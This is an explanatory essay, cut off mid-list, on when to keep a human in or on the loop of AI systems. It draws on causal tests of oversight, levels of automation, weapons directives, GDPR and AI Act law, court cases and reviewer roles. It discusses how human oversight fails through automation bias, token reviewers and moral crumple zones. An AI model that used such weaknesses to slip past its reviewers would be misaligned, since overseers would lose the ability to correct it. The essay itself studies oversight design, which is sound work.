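# When to keep a human in the loop of an AI system, and how to specify the human's role or the acceptable quality of unchecked output

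## Three arrangements: approval, supervision and full automation

An organisation that uses an AI system must decide who, if anyone, checks its output. Under approval, which engineers and lawyers usually call "human in the loop", a person approves each output before it counts. Under supervision, usually called "human on the loop", a person watches the system and steps in when something goes wrong. Under full automation, the system runs alone and nobody checks the individual outputs. The choice affects cost, speed, the number of errors that reach people, and who answers for them.

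Writers use these phrases loosely. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) quote a typical definition of "human in the loop", in which human input stays in the process "at some level", and call it too vague to mean anything in practice. They call the result "humanwashing", where a vendor mentions a human and the buyer feels safer, though nobody has said what the human does. Some usages also contradict each other, so two people can agree to keep a human in the loop and have opposite designs in mind. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) reserves "human in the loop" for systems in which the AI drives the decisions and people come in only for exceptions, which most other authors would call "on the loop".

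### One causal test

You can mostly tell these arrangements apart by whether the output would take effect if the person did nothing. An output takes effect when it changes something outside the system, such as when a payment leaves an account or a car changes lanes.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes replacing the image of a loop with a causal account of the person's role. On this account, a person is in the loop of a decision process if the process can never yield an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process yields a decision whenever nobody outside it intervenes, but that person could prevent, change or override the decision.

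The test settles some cases that look doubtful. A manager who must sign off every output, and signs them all without reading, is still in the loop because nothing happens until she signs. A second manager who reads every output carefully and can stop any of them, but never finds cause to, is on the loop because each output would have gone ahead without him. Baum and Laux think he still served a purpose, because he would have resisted a bad output, even though his watching made no difference to the outputs that went through.

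The test establishes a person's role but not how well they perform it, so a careless manager passes as easily as a careful one. Baum and Laux therefore add a separate notion, the human overseer, whom the organisation has systematically prepared and who is in a position to monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. They argue that overseeing is always on-the-loop work, even when the overseer's approval is also required before the process can continue. The two jobs can conflict, because a person who must approve each step is part of the process and has a queue to clear, which makes it hard for them to judge whether the process is any good. Where one person must do both, Baum and Laux suggest either having an independent overseer at a higher level look at the aggregate patterns or designing the system to show where the operator's judgment departs from an outside benchmark.

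Baum and Laux also ask where the person's judgment comes from, which is separate from the gate and the switch. A judge who reads a risk score can still reason about the case without it, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality overlay could not form the same judgment with the overlay off. They call the judge's relation to the machine complementary and the surgeon's hybrid, and they allow for degrees in between. The distinction matters when the person is meant to be an independent check, because a reviewer who has learned to see cases the way the system represents them will tend to miss what the system misses.

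### Before, during and after

Supervision can happen at three different times. In synchronous supervision, as Baum and Laux call it, a person watches the system operate and can stop an output before it takes effect. A typical example is an operator monitoring a fleet of warehouse robots from a dashboard.

Asynchronous supervision happens after the system has acted, through logs or periodic audits, and mostly changes what the system does next. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors reviewed anonymised chats between an AI learning assistant and 159 students, and commented on at least five conversations a week. By the time a tutor read a bad answer, the student had already received it. The lecturer used the tutors' comments to update the assistant only once,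 and the tutors stayed unsure whether their work made any difference.

In anticipatory supervision, a person sets limits in advance on what the system may do, observes how it behaves within them, and revises them. Baum and Laux insist on the last step, because a limit that nobody can revisit is part of the system's design rather than a form of supervision.

Where a system holds its decisions and releases them only after a batch review, they count the reviewer as a synchronous supervisor with a delay. That seems too quick, because by their own test the reviewer's role depends on what triggers the release. The reviewer is supervising if the batch goes out at five o'clock whether or not anyone has opened it, but approving if it waits until the reviewer releases it.

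This scheme has no separate category for full automation. If a system runs within preset limits and no one looks at its outputs, Baum and Laux would still count whoever set the limits as a human on the loop. For someone choosing an arrangement, it makes sense instead to call a system fully automated if its outputs take effect without anyone checking them individually, before or after. Such a system may still have limits, and staff may still test a few of its outputs to estimate how many of the rest are wrong. Because no one checks every output for mistakes, the case for running the system has to rest on evidence about its outputs in general.

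### One system, several arrangements

The test applies to a decision process, and most systems contain several. Baum and Laux's example is a self-driving car. The car asks the driver to confirm each lane change, so the driver is a gate for lane changes. It picks its own route around traffic unless the driver objects, so the driver is a switch for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, so the driver can at most adjust the settings in advance, such as the trigger's sensitivity. The driver holds three positions at once, and whether the car has a human in the loop depends on which decision is meant.

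In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They argued that a designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For example, a system might collect and analyse patient records with no human help but leave the choice of treatment to a doctor.

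### Where the idea of levels came from

The classic treatment of how to divide work between people and machines comes from air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951) described four possible designs, ranging from fully automatic control, through automatic control with a human monitor, to human controllers with better equipment. It also compared the abilities of people and machines in an eleven-item list, which *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints. People came out ahead on six items, including improvisation, inductive reasoning and judgment, and machines on five, including speed and routine work. Engineers have used the list ever since to divide up tasks, despite the objection that automating one part of a job changes the rest of it.

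*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, replaced the choice between manual and automatic with ten levels of automation. Later authors condensed these into the short scale that most people now cite. The right-hand column of the table below applies the causal test to that scale.

| Level | What the computer does | Arrangement |
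|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The person does the work |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a few of them, or a single suggestion | Human in the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Human in the loop |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Human on the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Human on the loop, if the person can still correct the result |
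| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Human on the loop if someone regularly asks; otherwise full automation |
| 9–10 | Acts, and informs the person only if it so decides, or not at all | Full automation |

Baum and Laux point out that moving from level 5 to level 6 changes the kind of control a person has, because the system no longer needs approval to act and instead acts unless the person vetoes it. If the person is busy, asleep or distracted, the work stops at level 5 but continues unchecked at level 6.

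Another weakness of the scale is that its single line from human control to computer autonomy implies that more of one means less of the other. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) puts automation and human control on separate axes and recommends designs that are high on both. The causal test is broadly compatible with this, because a system can do nearly all the work of a decision, including drafting the letter, and still need a person to send it.

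### A clinic, and the terms for measuring it

Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to decide requests for repeat prescriptions. The system handles 10,000 requests a month, and either issues the prescription or refuses it and tells the patient to see a doctor. It gets 2% of the decisions wrong, or 200 a month. Some of these wrong decisions renew a drug that the patient should have stopped taking, and others refuse a drug that the patient needs.

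With a human in the loop, no decision leaves the clinic until a pharmacist approves it. With a human on the loop, either decisions go out at the end of the day unless the pharmacist stops them, or they go out at once and she reads the log the next morning and rings patients whose decisions look wrong. Under full automation, decisions go out and nobody checks them individually. The clinic can also mix these arrangements, as the car does. For example, the system could issue prescriptions alone while a pharmacist approves every refusal.

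Output fidelity is how closely a system's outputs match correct or faithful ones, on a stated measure. If the measure is the share of right decisions, the clinic's system scores 98%. If the measure counts allowing a dangerous drug combination as a hundred times worse than a needless refusal, the same decisions might score very well or very badly, depending on which mistakes make up the 2%. A fidelity figure is therefore hard to interpret without its measure.

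The reviewer's performance needs measuring too. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, note that overseers can miss a system's errors and can also introduce new ones. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. A pharmacist who spots a wrong dose but replaces it with another wrong dose has not caught the error. The false override rate is the share of the system's right outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. This rate is easy to forget, but right decisions in the clinic outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a low false override rate can cancel much of the gain from a good catch rate.

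Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent scrutiny. It lowers the share of errors that reviewers catch, so requiring human approval does not by itself ensure that the output is properly checked. A pharmacist who has approved several hundred correct decisions in a row may well approve the next one because the earlier ones were correct.

The last term, the non-inferiority margin, comes from clinical trials, where researchers often need to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment is no worse than the standard one. Because no finite trial can show that two treatments are exactly equal, researchers decide in advance the largest shortfall against current practice that they will accept as "no worse". This is the margin, and the trial tests whether the true shortfall is smaller. For the clinic, a margin of half a percentage point would mean tolerating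 up to five more wrong decisions per thousand than the staff made before the system arrived. Someone has to choose the margin by judging how much extra error the savings are worth, and to whom, because it cannot be calculated from statistics alone.

### Five views on the choice

People who agree on all these definitions still disagree about which arrangement to use. Their positions come down to five:

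- A person must make the decisions that seriously affect people, however accurate the machine is.
- An organisation should keep a person only to do a named job, which a role specification sets out in writing: what the person is there to do, with what information, time and authority, and how anyone will know whether it worked.
- The system should act by default, while people supervise it and step in by exception.
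- Each case should go to whichever handles it better, with the system passing to a person the cases that it is likely to get wrong, a practice known as deferral.
- A system may run unchecked once its output meets a written fidelity standard, provided that people keep testing a random audit sample of its outputs and watch for drift, the changes in inputs, system or world that make old test results out of date.

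## The view that a person must make decisions that seriously affect people

On this view, people must make some decisions even where a machine would get more of them right. The usual examples are refusing asylum, stopping someone's benefits, sacking a worker and firing a missile. The strict form of the view doesn't depend on accuracy, so better models wouldn't weaken it. Most of its defenders are less strict, and mix arguments that depend on what machines can do with arguments that don't. The arguments also support different arrangements, only some of which require a person to approve every case.

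### A hearing, and the possibility of mercy

A woman whose benefits have been stopped will want to tell somebody that the record is wrong or that her circumstances are unusual, and to get a reason that responds to what she said. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that it matters who listens. They think that in a democracy, the people who judge should be open to judgment themselves. A juror, for example, might one day stand trial, and can imagine what a prison sentence would do to her own life. A machine can't be judged in this way, so on their account its verdict lacks something even when it is correct.

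But a hearing doesn't require a person to make every decision. The office could let a system grant claims and send every refusal to an official, since nobody asks for a hearing about a claim that was granted. Or it could let the system decide everything and offer a quick appeal to a person. Alex Sobel, the MP who chairs the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, asks for something close to the second option in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). He says people should know when AI plays a part in decisions about them, and have redress if it goes wrong. Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), doubts that people gain much from a human decider, since humans can be biased and opaque too. He would rather give people a right to a well-calibrated machine.

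The case for discretion goes back to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws use general terms, so cases eventually come up that the lawmaker did not foresee. The judge should decide them as the lawmaker would have if he had known about them. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, made a similar argument about computers in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). John McCarthy, another computer scientist, had asked him what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and had answered "nothing". Weizenbaum thought that a judge's understanding comes from living a human life, and that people should keep some tasks whether or not a computer can do them.

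This argument works well against a program that applies fixed rules, since the programmer has to foresee every exception. It works less well against a current language model, which can read a letter about a missed deadline and a dying parent and recommend leniency that nobody wrote a rule for. But the argument still holds as a point about authority, because mercy usually means that someone with the power to enforce a rule chooses not to, and can defend the choice afterwards. If a model waives the deadline for one applicant in twenty, the office has a leniency policy that no official adopted, and the rejected applicants have nobody to argue with. So a person should probably decide the hard cases, or at least hear appeals from them, though it doesn't follow that a person should approve the easy ones.

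### Someone to answer for the result

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). When a machine learns from experience, its maker cannot fully predict what it will do and its operator cannot fully control it, so each can fairly say they did not choose the harm. Putting a person in the loop seems like an easy way to close the gap, because whoever approves the output is then responsible for it.

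Oregon has made this view state policy. Its *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) requires a responsible individual to confirm that an AI output is correct and suitable, and that they will stand behind it, before anyone releases it or acts on it. The reviewer should be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me", and be comfortable with that.

Keeping the promise can take little work. For low-risk internal uses, the reviewer scans the output and verifies the facts that would cause harm if wrong, and an ordinary step such as closing a ticket can count as approval. Higher-risk uses need a more detailed plan. For repetitive jobs such as turning scanned pages into text, Oregon accepts that checking a sample may be enough. It is odd to call this a human in the loop, because the pages outside the sample take effect without anyone reading them. By the causal test, it is full automation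 with an audit sample, though that may well be a sensible way to process scans.

Accountability may not require a signature on every case. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes "human in command", in which people set the high-level functioning of a system. Someone in that position could answer for the pattern of its decisions. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) summarises a stricter test that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018. A system is under meaningful human control if it responds to the relevant human reasons, and if its behaviour can be traced back to people who understand their role and can bear responsibility for the consequences. A clerk who signs without understanding the system fails the second condition, but a director who commissioned the system, knows its weaknesses and can shut it down might meet it even if she never sees an individual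 case.

### Irreversible harm and the use of force

Lethal force is the clearest case for requiring a person's approval beforehand, and the one where this view has the most support, because an appeal can do little for someone who has been killed.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his own mistake to argue that a person must make decisions that seriously affect people. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. He thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped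 him, but he objects to letting the machine make the decision.

This story is weak evidence that people judge well, because the person had every advantage and still got it wrong. It better supports the argument about responsibility, since everyone knew within minutes whose decision it had been. Ramos also argues that AI computes rather than judges, and that more data will not enable it to tell a child playing by the road from one planting a bomb. He allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are simpler. But his argument about judgment relies on a prediction about machines, and it would no longer hold if a system made such distinctions more reliably than soldiers do.

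Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that machines should not hold the power of life and death over people because they have no morality and do not die. Better targeting would not answer this objection. In a 2018 white paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the US government made the opposing case that automated targeting could hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. If that is right, requiring a human decision will sometimes kill civilians whom a machine would have spared. Defenders of Heyns's view must either accept those deaths or fall back on the claim that machines are worse at targeting.

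### What US weapons policy requires

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this judgment covers how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not mean manual control. A commander can therefore satisfy the directive by carefully deciding to launch a weapon that then selects its own targets, although many people believe that the directive bans autonomous weapons or requires a human to fire each shot.

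Much of the rest of the directive concerns what happens before anyone uses the weapon. The department must test it in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. The weapon must finish its engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for more input. If the system changes, for instance through machine learning, the testing starts again. Covered systems also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for "urgent military need". Congress must now be notified of any waiver. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, mines or cyber weapons.

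So the directive mostly provides for what Baum and Laux call anticipatory supervision, where people set limits in advance. It leaves open how much judgment is "appropriate". The US government calls the word deliberately flexible, because the right amount varies with the weapon and the setting. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers human judgment essential to obeying the laws of war, and criticised the 2023 revision for keeping this ambiguity.

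Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* illustrates this difficulty with a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The commander approved an attack on the formation, and it is unclear whether that approval covers a search for each tank separately, or who is responsible if the search goes wrong. The commander's approval is still the human gate, but the decision about what to attack is now made after it.

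On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, orders an update of the directive and places accountability for military AI within the chain of command rather than with external regulators. Just Security gives the deadline for the update as 90 days. Five days after the signing, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would specify what human judgment involves. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to allow supervision, intervention and manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. The draft also urges the military to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Its only absolute rule is that AI may not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though the rule would not stop AI from helping to choose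 the targets.

Written requirements may have little effect if programmes ignore them. A congressional watchdog reported in October 2026 that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

### What European and British law requires

The best-known civilian example of this view is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can obtain human intervention, give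 their side and contest the result, much as they could at a hearing.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could seat somebody at the end of the process and say that the article no longer applied. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A company therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having a person make the final decision, because it also matters how much that person relies on the automated output.

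A Dutch appeal court reached a similar conclusion about Uber. The company had accused drivers of fraud and locked them out of its app. When the drivers sued in Amsterdam, Uber replied that its staff had reviewed their cases. The district court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Court of Appeal found too little evidence that the staff's role was much more than symbolic.

The Dutch data protection authority went further in August 2026 and fined Uber €824,990,000. Uber had temporarily suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently closed others over low ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention", according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). CNIL, the French regulator, had received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber will appeal (The Next Web, *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*).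 The company says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them (Hennis, 2026, *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*).

A company can wait a day for someone to read the file before closing a driver's account over ratings. Fraud may require an immediate block, but the driver earns nothing while it lasts, so a review the next morning is much better than one three weeks later.

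Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or stop its output. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most systems this amounts to a human on the loop, because Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve the output before it is used. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but most companies now have until December 2027, according to *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune,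 2026).

Britain, by contrast, has loosened its rule. Since 5 February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may make most significant decisions by solely automated means, provided that they tell the person, let them make representations, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee that the Act had helped to "decimate" people's protections, Computer Weekly reported. The change does shift the work onto the person affected, who now has to notice that something went wrong and ask for a human. Under the old rule, the organisation needed a special ground before it could automate the decision.

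*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by Shoosmiths for London's councils, explains that human review has two roles in British law. It can keep a decision from counting as solely automated, and it is one of the safeguards an organisation may have to provide when a decision is solely automated. A token reviewer would defeat the purpose in both cases, so the legal test is whether the human involvement was "meaningful".

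The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, has applied this test to hiring. It considers managers meaningfully involved if they make the final decision on each candidate. If people review only the high scorers, the low scorers get no human involvement, even if experts designed the scoring model. Chambers reports that the regulator spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions, often without realising it.

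According to Crick's summary, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights states in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough, and that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. The report also calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. The government had two months to reply, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* notes that the deadline passed without any commitments.

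### The person who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish thinks that having a person in the loop can misplace responsibility for an accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator can take the blame for an accident despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

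The aftermath of a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, fits her description fairly well. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, and only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was prosecuted. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, because she had been looking at her phone, but Uber had designed her job, which was to sit alone for hours in a car that mostly drove itself and react within seconds when it failed.

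Oregon's "it's on me" test could lead to the same result in an office. A caseworker who accepts responsibility for an output gains no control over the model that produced it, and the vendor doesn't have to sign anything. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found a similar problem between companies, where developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which are often less able to spot the risks. The committee would place the responsibility for preventing harm on whoever is best able to prevent it. That seems the right principle for individuals too, so a signature alone should do very little to determine who is liable.

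Ben Green objects to the rules themselves. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that they often ask for things that, on the evidence, people cannot reliably do. Besides letting errors through, a requirement for human oversight reassures the public, so it can help an agency adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm that it would otherwise have had to defend on the merits. Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the system went live.

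### Authority, time and information

Defenders of the view reasonably reply that both critics are describing bad oversight. They say the law should require a reviewer with real authority, enough time and the right information, and should treat anyone with less as no reviewer at all. Hennis offers a practical version of this standard for decisions about workers. The reviewer can reach a different outcome, and does so often enough to show it. They can see why the system flagged this particular person, and they have the time, training and standing to disagree even when a manager doesn't want them to. Such a reviewer is much less of a crumple zone, because they had some control over the result. The Amsterdam ruling suggests that courts are willing to look for this kind of evidence.

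Still, a reviewer can have all of this and miss the errors. Experiments can show whether reviewers improve results, but a statute cannot. Reviewers' skill may also fade. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that professionals build and keep their expertise by dealing with one another, and that a confident machine answer gives them less reason to ask a colleague. An organisation could give its reviewer every formal power and still gradually lose the judgment needed to use those powers well.

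Careful review is also expensive in staff time. If the pharmacist at the prescription clinic spends ten seconds on each of its 10,000 monthly requests, the job takes about 28 hours a month, but few people would call that a review. At three minutes each, it takes 500 hours, which is more than three full-time pharmacists can work in a month. No law covered here specifies how long a review must take, so the organisation that pays for the time also decides how much is enough.

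The hardest problem is defining "meaningful". The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. This definition is sensible, but it is incompatible with the strict view, because a reviewer who made the decisions slightly worse would have no meaningful role, however well she listened. Someone who thinks that people are entitled to a human decision has to say how many extra errors they would accept to preserve that entitlement. Suppose the clinic's pharmacist, deciding alone, would get 3% of requests wrong where the system gets 2% wrong. Insisting on her decision would mean 100 more wrong prescriptions or refusals a month. Hardly anyone would accept that for repeat prescriptions, but many people would accept a similar increase in errors to have a human decide whether a person goes to prison.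 The phrase "similarly significant" is little help with the cases in between.

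## The view that a person should be kept only to do a named job

"Meaningful" involvement is hard to define partly because it depends on what the person is there to do. A reviewer who cannot change an output cannot correct errors, but might still be the right person to explain decisions to the people affected. On this view, nobody should add a person to an AI system before writing down that person's job.

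Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, make the fullest case for this view. The three American law professors disagree about how well machines decide, and take no joint position on which decisions to automate. They argue that a person and a machine together form a hybrid system with faults of its own, and that lawmakers who want a person involved should therefore state why, because otherwise nobody can tell whether adding the person worked. Some of their examples are people who only take over in an emergency, so the argument covers supervision as well as approval.

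### The MABA-MABA trap

Crootof and colleagues describe a trap for lawmakers who add a person to a system because algorithms cope badly with unusual cases and people handle them well. The lawmakers expect to get machine speed plus human judgment. Their reasoning follows a "MABA-MABA" list, short for "men are better at, machines are better at", of the kind Fitts drew up in 1951. Such a list describes people and machines working separately, but when they work together, each affects how the other performs. The person's new job may be to watch a screen for rare failures, which people do badly, and their old skills may fade. The system can then combine human slowness with machine rigidity.

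The destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship in August 2017, and ten sailors died. Its new navigation system had proved prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He did not know that this mode removed several safeguards and allowed helmsmen to transfer steering between stations without realising it. The display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither of two helmsmen noticed that the wrong station had control. The captain's distrust was reasonable, and most people would want it from a human check, but it helped cause the collision. The Navy charged him with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

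One collision is not enough evidence to tell how often combinations of a human and a machine go wrong, and some work well. For a time, teams of a human and a computer played better chess than either did alone. But it is a mistake to expect this result from a combination that was not designed to produce it.

### Correcting the system and taking over from it

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles, and one person often fills several. The first is corrective, and it comes in three kinds.

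The most familiar job for a human reviewer is correcting plain errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud. It sent them questionnaires, often to mailboxes that nobody was checking, and began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who did not reply. A later audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% were wrong. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so the gap only roughly indicates how much reviewers helped, and a 44% error rate is still terrible. A reviewer in this role needs the claimant's file as well as the system's verdict, time to read it, and the power to change the result. By mixing in cases whose right answers it already knows, the agency can measure how often reviewers catch errors and how often they overturn correct results.

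A system can also be right in general but wrong in a particular case. A tool that estimates the risk of a treatment might assume that doctors can give a blood transfusion if necessary, but a Jehovah's Witness would refuse one. To correct for this, a doctor needs to know facts that the system lacks and be free to override its recommendation. An auditor could read a sample of overrides and count how many were based on such facts. If few were, the doctor is mostly replacing the system's general judgment with their own, and similar patients will get different treatment.

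Correcting bias requires different information from the other jobs. Facial recognition has made more mistakes with Black women than with White men, which may be one reason lawmakers in the EU and Colorado want a person to verify matches. But an officer who sees one match at a time cannot see that pattern. She needs error rates for each group, and her review should be judged by whether it narrows the gap between those rates.

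In the second role, resilience, the person takes over or shuts the system down when it fails, as a pilot should if the autopilot puts the plane into a dive. Pilots need a clear warning, controls that work without the automation, and practice. Drills are the obvious way to test whether they can take over. After two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, investigators found a design flaw in the plane's automated flight-control system. Pilots later used the wrong procedures in simulated emergencies involving that system. Boeing had not required simulator training for the plane, and recommended it only after those simulations.

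### Reasons, respect and responsibility

An official who explains an AI system's decision to the person affected, such as a prisoner refused parole, has a justificatory role. Crootof and colleagues point out that she needs to understand how the system reached its result but doesn't need the power to change it. She may, however, invent a plausible reason afterwards. One test is to change the fact she cited and run the case again. If she cited missed appointments, and the system still refuses parole when the record shows none, her explanation was incomplete at best. A false explanation may still persuade people. In a 2021 study that Crootof and colleagues cite, people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, so an official could make a decision more acceptable just by delivering it.

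The dignitary role rests on the idea that a machine's decision about a person treats them as an object. This idea might justify keeping judges in charge of sentencing even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better than they do. It gives no reason to have a human decide whether to shoot down an incoming missile. In the strong version, human involvement is valuable in itself, so the only thing to test is whether a human took part. The weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, values the human decision-maker for what they do, such as listening. Under that version, a judge needs time for a hearing and the freedom to act on what she hears. The court could ask defendants whether they got to tell their side, and check whether anything they said ever changed a sentence.

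The accountability role is more demanding. A doctor whose software only makes recommendations can fairly answer for the treatment if she has the power, information, judgment and time to decide for herself. An investigator can test this by reviewing past failures to work out what the doctor could have seen and done before the harm occurred. If the answer is usually "nothing", she is a moral crumple zone, or what Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge".

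### Roles that ask little of the person

Some people are in the loop mainly to show that somebody has done something about the risk, and they only need to be present. Crootof and colleagues call this the stand-in role and suspect that it is common. Their clerk at a motor vehicle office, who can only tell people "that's all the computer will let me do", comes close to it. The office could test whether she is a stand-in by handling some cases without her and checking whether any decision, or any applicant's experience, changes. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) explain in *Strange Loops* that people who wrongly think a human decided their case lose a real chance to contest the decision, and that the public finds it harder to debate whether it wants such decisions automated at all.

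In the friction role, a person is useful because they are slow. For example, a regulator worried about high-frequency trading could require a person to approve each trade. The person wouldn't need much expertise, but the system would have to wait for their approval. The role succeeds if trading slows by the intended amount.

A "warm body" is a person kept in the loop to preserve their job. For example, a driver might stay in an automated truck because a union negotiated it. The driver then needs a contract, and the measure of success is how many drivers keep their jobs and at what pay. This is a legitimate aim, but people often present it as a safety measure. If the driver is officially there to catch errors, nobody asks whether a better truck would catch more, and other road users may be harmed if the driver makes things worse.

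Finally, a person can be the interface between the system and its users, like a tax adviser who enters a client's details into specialised software and explains the result. The adviser has to understand both the client and the software. A firm can check the adviser's work by comparing the entries with the client's records and asking the client to explain the result back. The adviser may have no influence on the result, and so may not be in the loop.

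### When the roles conflict

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* describes the fire at Notre-Dame in April 2019, a case in which friction defeated resilience. French fire alarms do not call the fire brigade automatically, to avoid false callouts. At the cathedral, the alarm sent the word "fire", without an exact location, to an employee on his third day in the job. He phoned a guard, who had to check the attic, a six-minute climb, but went up the wrong building. More than half an hour passed before anyone called the brigade. The human check was there to prevent needless callouts, but it also delayed the response to a real fire. The alarm could instead have called the brigade after ten minutes unless someone had confirmed that there was no fire. By the causal test, that would have moved the employee from in the loop to on the loop.

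Holding a person accountable can also discourage them from correcting the system. Many American states require doctors and pharmacists to consult an algorithm before they prescribe or dispense controlled drugs such as opioids. The company behind it insists that its score is not meant to replace a doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing, although researchers worry that the tool wrongly flags cancer patients as people who shop around for drugs. The doctor is formally allowed to correct the system, but her liability gives her a strong reason to leave its errors alone. Whoever defines her job therefore has to say whether correction or accountability comes first, and protect her when she follows that priority.

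### How much the person can change

A person cannot do even a clearly defined job if the system gives them no way to do it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* classifies set-ups by how far the person can change the result. It treats the person as an oracle, which in computability theory is an outside source that a program can consult for answers it cannot work out itself. The classification depends on "real queries", the points where the person's answer affects which outputs are still possible.

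- In trivial monitoring there are no real queries, so the person can only let the system continue or stop it. A route planner offers one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it.
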